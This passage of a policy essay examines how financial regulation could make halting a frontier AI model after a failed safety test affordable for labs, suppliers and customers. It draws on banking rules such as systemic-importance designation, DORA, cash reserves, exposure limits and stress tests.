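Firms not designated as systemically important may also get help. In 2023 US regulators protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, although its shareholders lost their money. Ramzanali (2026) calls this a bailout in *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, and points out that the bank was not on the list of systemically important institutions. If officials rescue unlisted firms, leaving AI companies off a list won't convince lenders that no rescue will come.

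Labeling an AI lab systemically important carries a further risk that banks don't face. If officials declared that a lab's failure could damage the whole economy, and its main model then failed a safety test, the lab could cite that finding to argue against a halt. The label would probably still help if it came with a large cash reserve, because the lab could survive the halt. With supervision alone, officials might become more cautious about ordering a halt while the lab was no better able to survive one.

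### Rules for critical technology suppliers

Europe and Britain have rules that apply to technology companies. Banks and insurers depend on a few suppliers of cloud computing and software, and financial regulators worry about what would happen if one of those suppliers stopped working.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets European supervisors designate critical providers. In November 2025 they designated the first 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can inspect these providers, demand information and recommend changes.

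In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. In July 2026, major AI and cloud companies were still only expected to join the list, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026).

Both regimes aim to keep services running, which can conflict with a halt. Shelby gives the example of a firm that replaces its rule-based system for monitoring transactions with an AI model and then dismantles the old system. If a lab withdrew such a model overnight, the firm might have to stop payments or let them through unchecked, so its financial regulator would have a reason to ask for a delay even if no AI company was in financial trouble.

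The same dependence can exist outside finance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organization may keep the legal right to switch off an AI system but find that right hard to exercise because it has no workable alternative to the system. This pressure to keep a model running comes from its users, so paying the lab's creditors would not remove it.

However, continuity rules can also prepare customers for a halt. DORA requires financial firms to have exit plans for the technology services that support their critical functions. As a last resort, national authorities can order the firms they supervise to suspend use of a critical provider's service until the provider deals with the risks supervisors have identified. Such an order would halt the service for one group of customers, but DORA allows it for risks to the financial firms, not to the public in general.

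Shelby proposes that firms sort their AI systems by how important and how replaceable each one is. A customer-service assistant may be important, but a firm that still has a staffed call centre can manage without it. If the firm cuts the call centre's staff to save money, the centre can no longer serve as a backup, even if the firm's plans still list it as one. Shelby therefore wants firms to practise switching to their backups and to keep the staff who know how to run them.

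The EU's other relevant label, "systemic risk" under the AI Act, applies to general-purpose models based on their capabilities. The law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that the Act assesses advanced models individually, whereas researchers of financial crises study how failures spread between institutions. The same model would get the same label whether its developer had no debts or was close to bankruptcy.

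### Obligations that rise with an AI company's importance

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, propose adapting the banking rules directly to AI companies. A company's obligations would become stricter as it became more important to the wider system, much as the largest global banks have to hold more capital.

A more detailed plan comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. It would create a category of "Systemically Important AI Institution" for labs whose failure or compromise would have serious effects on the rest of the AI industry. The plan covers models that labs use internally, and Mehta would extend it to public releases later. The size of a lab's "safety buffer" would depend partly on a measure called effective compute-at-risk:

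ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the computing power used to train the model. On scales from 0 to 1, A measures how independently the model can act, and R measures how many users and other systems it can affect. A hypothetical model with C of 100, A of 0.8 and R of 0.5 has a score of 40. If the lab restricts access so that R drops to 0.05, the score falls to 4. A lab could therefore reduce its obligations by limiting a model's reach, which would reward a partial halt. Mehta would set a minimum value of R for highly capable models, because a lab can quickly connect an isolated model to other systems.

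The buffer also depends on how thoroughly people have tested the model. Each hour of testing counts for more if the tester is independent and has good access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if they can examine the model's internal workings, but as 200 if they can only send it requests. A third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

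Although described in banking terms, these buffers consist of extra testing, audits, time and restrictions on what the model can do, not money. They might prevent some failed evaluations, but a lab could meet every requirement and still be unable to pay its cloud company during a halt.

Mehta also turns the living will into a plan for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Writing the plan would show in advance which customers and systems depend on the model. This is probably the part of the proposal most useful for a deployment halt, since officials would otherwise discover those dependencies only when something stopped working.

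Mehta acknowledges that the measures are uncertain estimates and might create false confidence. The comparison is also limited because a central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent tool for stopping an AI system that has already spread, which is a reason to act before one does. If a halt caused financial trouble, however, the government could still lend to the lab's creditors.

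### Reforms for a crash

Ramzanali expects Congress will have to respond to an AI crash in a hurry, and wants it to prepare now. He opposes bailing out AI companies, related technology companies or the financial firms exposed to them. He was writing about overinvestment, but several of his proposals would also change what happens if a frontier model were halted.

He would ban suppliers from buying shares in their customers if such deals helped cause a crash. Chipmakers and cloud companies would pay out the profits they now invest in labs to their shareholders, who could invest the money across many companies. If a customer's model was halted, a supplier would then lose sales but not the value of shares in that customer. However, the labs might have to find new investors, and a lab would be especially vulnerable to a halt while looking for them.

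Ramzanali also wants public disclosure of all data-centre financing, and a ban on large debt deals that hide where the money comes from. Officials could then see which lenders a halt would hurt. His example is an $8 billion data centre that two infrastructure companies are building for Anthropic with financing from JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. Google, which both invests in Anthropic and sells to it, has guaranteed the project. A regulator deciding whether Anthropic could survive a halt would need to know about all these ties.

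Other proposals by Ramzanali could work against a halt. If the government did help companies in a crash, he would want something in return for the public, such as shares. That would create the same conflict of interest as the stake OpenAI has offered. He also wants to separate AI development from the ownership of data centres, and compares this to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Google's AI lab is now one of the labs best able to afford a halt, but under this rule it would presumably lose either its rich parent company or its data centres.

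West asked Congress to strengthen financial oversight of AI funding before a crisis occurs. She criticized a Labor Department proposal that would let retirement accounts hold more private equity and private credit, because it would expose workers' savings to investments already under pressure. If those savings helped finance data centres, politicians would have another reason to fear the losses from a halt. West did not discuss SIFI designation or safety halts.

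### Making a halt affordable

A measure designed for halts would aim to keep firms paying their bills while a model was off the market. The table lists five such measures, some of them adapted from banking rules.

| Measure | Effect during a halt | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reserve | The lab can pay its bills for a set number of months | Inference from banks' liquidity rules |
| Limit on exposure to one customer | One lab's missed payments can't bankrupt a supplier | Inference from banks' exposure limits |
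| Clause suspending payments | The lab pays later without defaulting | Inference from contract rules for failing banks |
| Stress test with a halt scenario | Officials learn which firms would run out of cash | Inference from bank stress tests |
| Tested fallback | Customers keep working without the halted model | Shelby; *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* |

#### A reserve for a halt of fixed length

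Large banks have to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A similar rule for labs could use this calculation:

Reserve = months of halt × (monthly bills − monthly income that would remain)

The lab in the earlier default example had to pay its cloud company 5 a month, but earned only about 3.3 a month during the halt. It would need a reserve of 10 for a six-month halt and 20 for a year. A halt as long as the 20-month grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX would require about 33.

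Anthropic could easily meet such a rule. If a halt removed half of its revenue, it would take in about $2.8 billion a month, based on its third-quarter rate. Its purchase commitments and leases for the year from 30 September average about $5.9 billion a month. Covering the difference for six months would take about $19 billion, before salaries and other costs, and Anthropic had $131 billion in October. The rule would matter more for a lab that needed new investors to pay its bills.

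A lab can't spend its reserve on chips, so one that held a reserve voluntarily might fall behind competitors that did not. The rule would therefore have to apply to all labs. Farhi and Tirole's model suggests another benefit of a common rule. If every lab has to hold a reserve, no lab can count on the others' weakness to force officials to spare them all.

However, the length of halt that the reserve covers could become a deadline. If everyone knew that the reserve lasted six months, pressure to lift the halt would grow in the fifth month, whether or not the lab had fixed the model. Officials would need a plan for longer halts, such as emergency loans or an orderly bankruptcy that kept the lab's safe products running.

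#### Limits on dependence on one lab

The Fed generally limits a large bank's exposure to any one borrower or trading partner to 25 percent of the bank's core capital. A similar limit could stop a cloud company from becoming so exposed to one lab that it would not survive the lab's failure.

Some suppliers depend heavily on OpenAI. West told the Senate that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing capacity from Oracle and $22 billion from the neocloud CoreWeave. By Ramzanali's figures, CoreWeave had $14 billion of debt and $5 billion of revenue in 2025, so the OpenAI contract was worth more than four years of revenue at that rate.

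A contract's full value overstates the loss, because a supplier can rent unused capacity to someone else. A sensible limit would count unpaid bills and income the supplier could not replace. Neoclouds would still find this limit hard to meet, since there are few frontier labs to sell to. The limit might push more of the business to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can better absorb a loss, but the shift would make the industry more concentrated.

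#### Clauses that delay payment

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required large banks to include a clause in many of their financial contracts that stops the other party from cancelling immediately when a bank fails. This gives officials time to keep the bank's important services running. A contract for computing capacity could similarly let a lab delay some payments during a safety halt and bar the cloud company from cutting the lab off.

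The delay only moves the shortage to another firm unless other creditors also wait. In the default example, the lab could pay 40 of the 60 it owed and postpone the remaining 20. The cloud company would then have 45 and owe 50, so the missed payment would be the cloud company's rather than the lab's, but it would be only 5 short. If the cloud company held a reserve of 5, or its own lenders agreed to wait for that amount, both firms could get through the year. Without the delay, the lab would have needed a reserve of 20.

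Such a clause would tempt a lab to declare a safety halt whenever demand was weak and it wanted to postpone its bills. An outside auditor or regulator should therefore have to confirm the failed evaluation before the clause takes effect. The lab should still owe the postponed payments, perhaps with interest, so that the cloud company can borrow against them.

#### Stress tests and fallbacks

The Fed could test how a halt would affect banks without designating any AI company, because it already writes the scenarios for large banks' stress tests. One scenario could make a single lab's best-selling model unavailable for six months. A harsher one could assume that several labs' models had the same fault. Mehta also proposes exercises for AI emergencies, but they would measure how quickly people contained a danger, not which firms ran out of cash.

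These tests would miss much of the risk if they covered only banks, since private lenders and insurers hold a lot of the riskier debt. Regulators would also have to act on the results. If a test showed large losses and regulators did not require larger cash reserves, opponents of a halt would have a precise figure to quote.

Shelby's advice on backups was meant for financial firms, but a lab could apply it too. It could keep an older model ready, reserve enough chips to serve most customers with it, and occasionally switch some customers over to check that their systems still worked. The lab would then keep part of its income during a halt, so it would need a smaller cash reserve. This would not help if the older model had the same fault as the halted one, and the older model might be too weak to be useful to some customers.

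#### Who could require these measures

Congress would probably have to pass a law to make labs hold cash reserves. Investors and suppliers could act sooner by putting conditions in their contracts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that funds, insurers, cloud companies and customers insist on outside supervision before they provide money or computing capacity. Its first, smaller request is that labs publicly name the people who can stop a model and say whether anyone has tested that power.

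Rosenbacke and colleagues also doubt that investors will slow the industry down by themselves, because their money "bets on speed". Still, even a lender that cares little about safety has a financial reason to ask how a lab would pay its debts during a halt. The lender has the most power to demand an answer before it signs the loan. After a model fails its evaluation, the lender may care more about getting the product back on sale.
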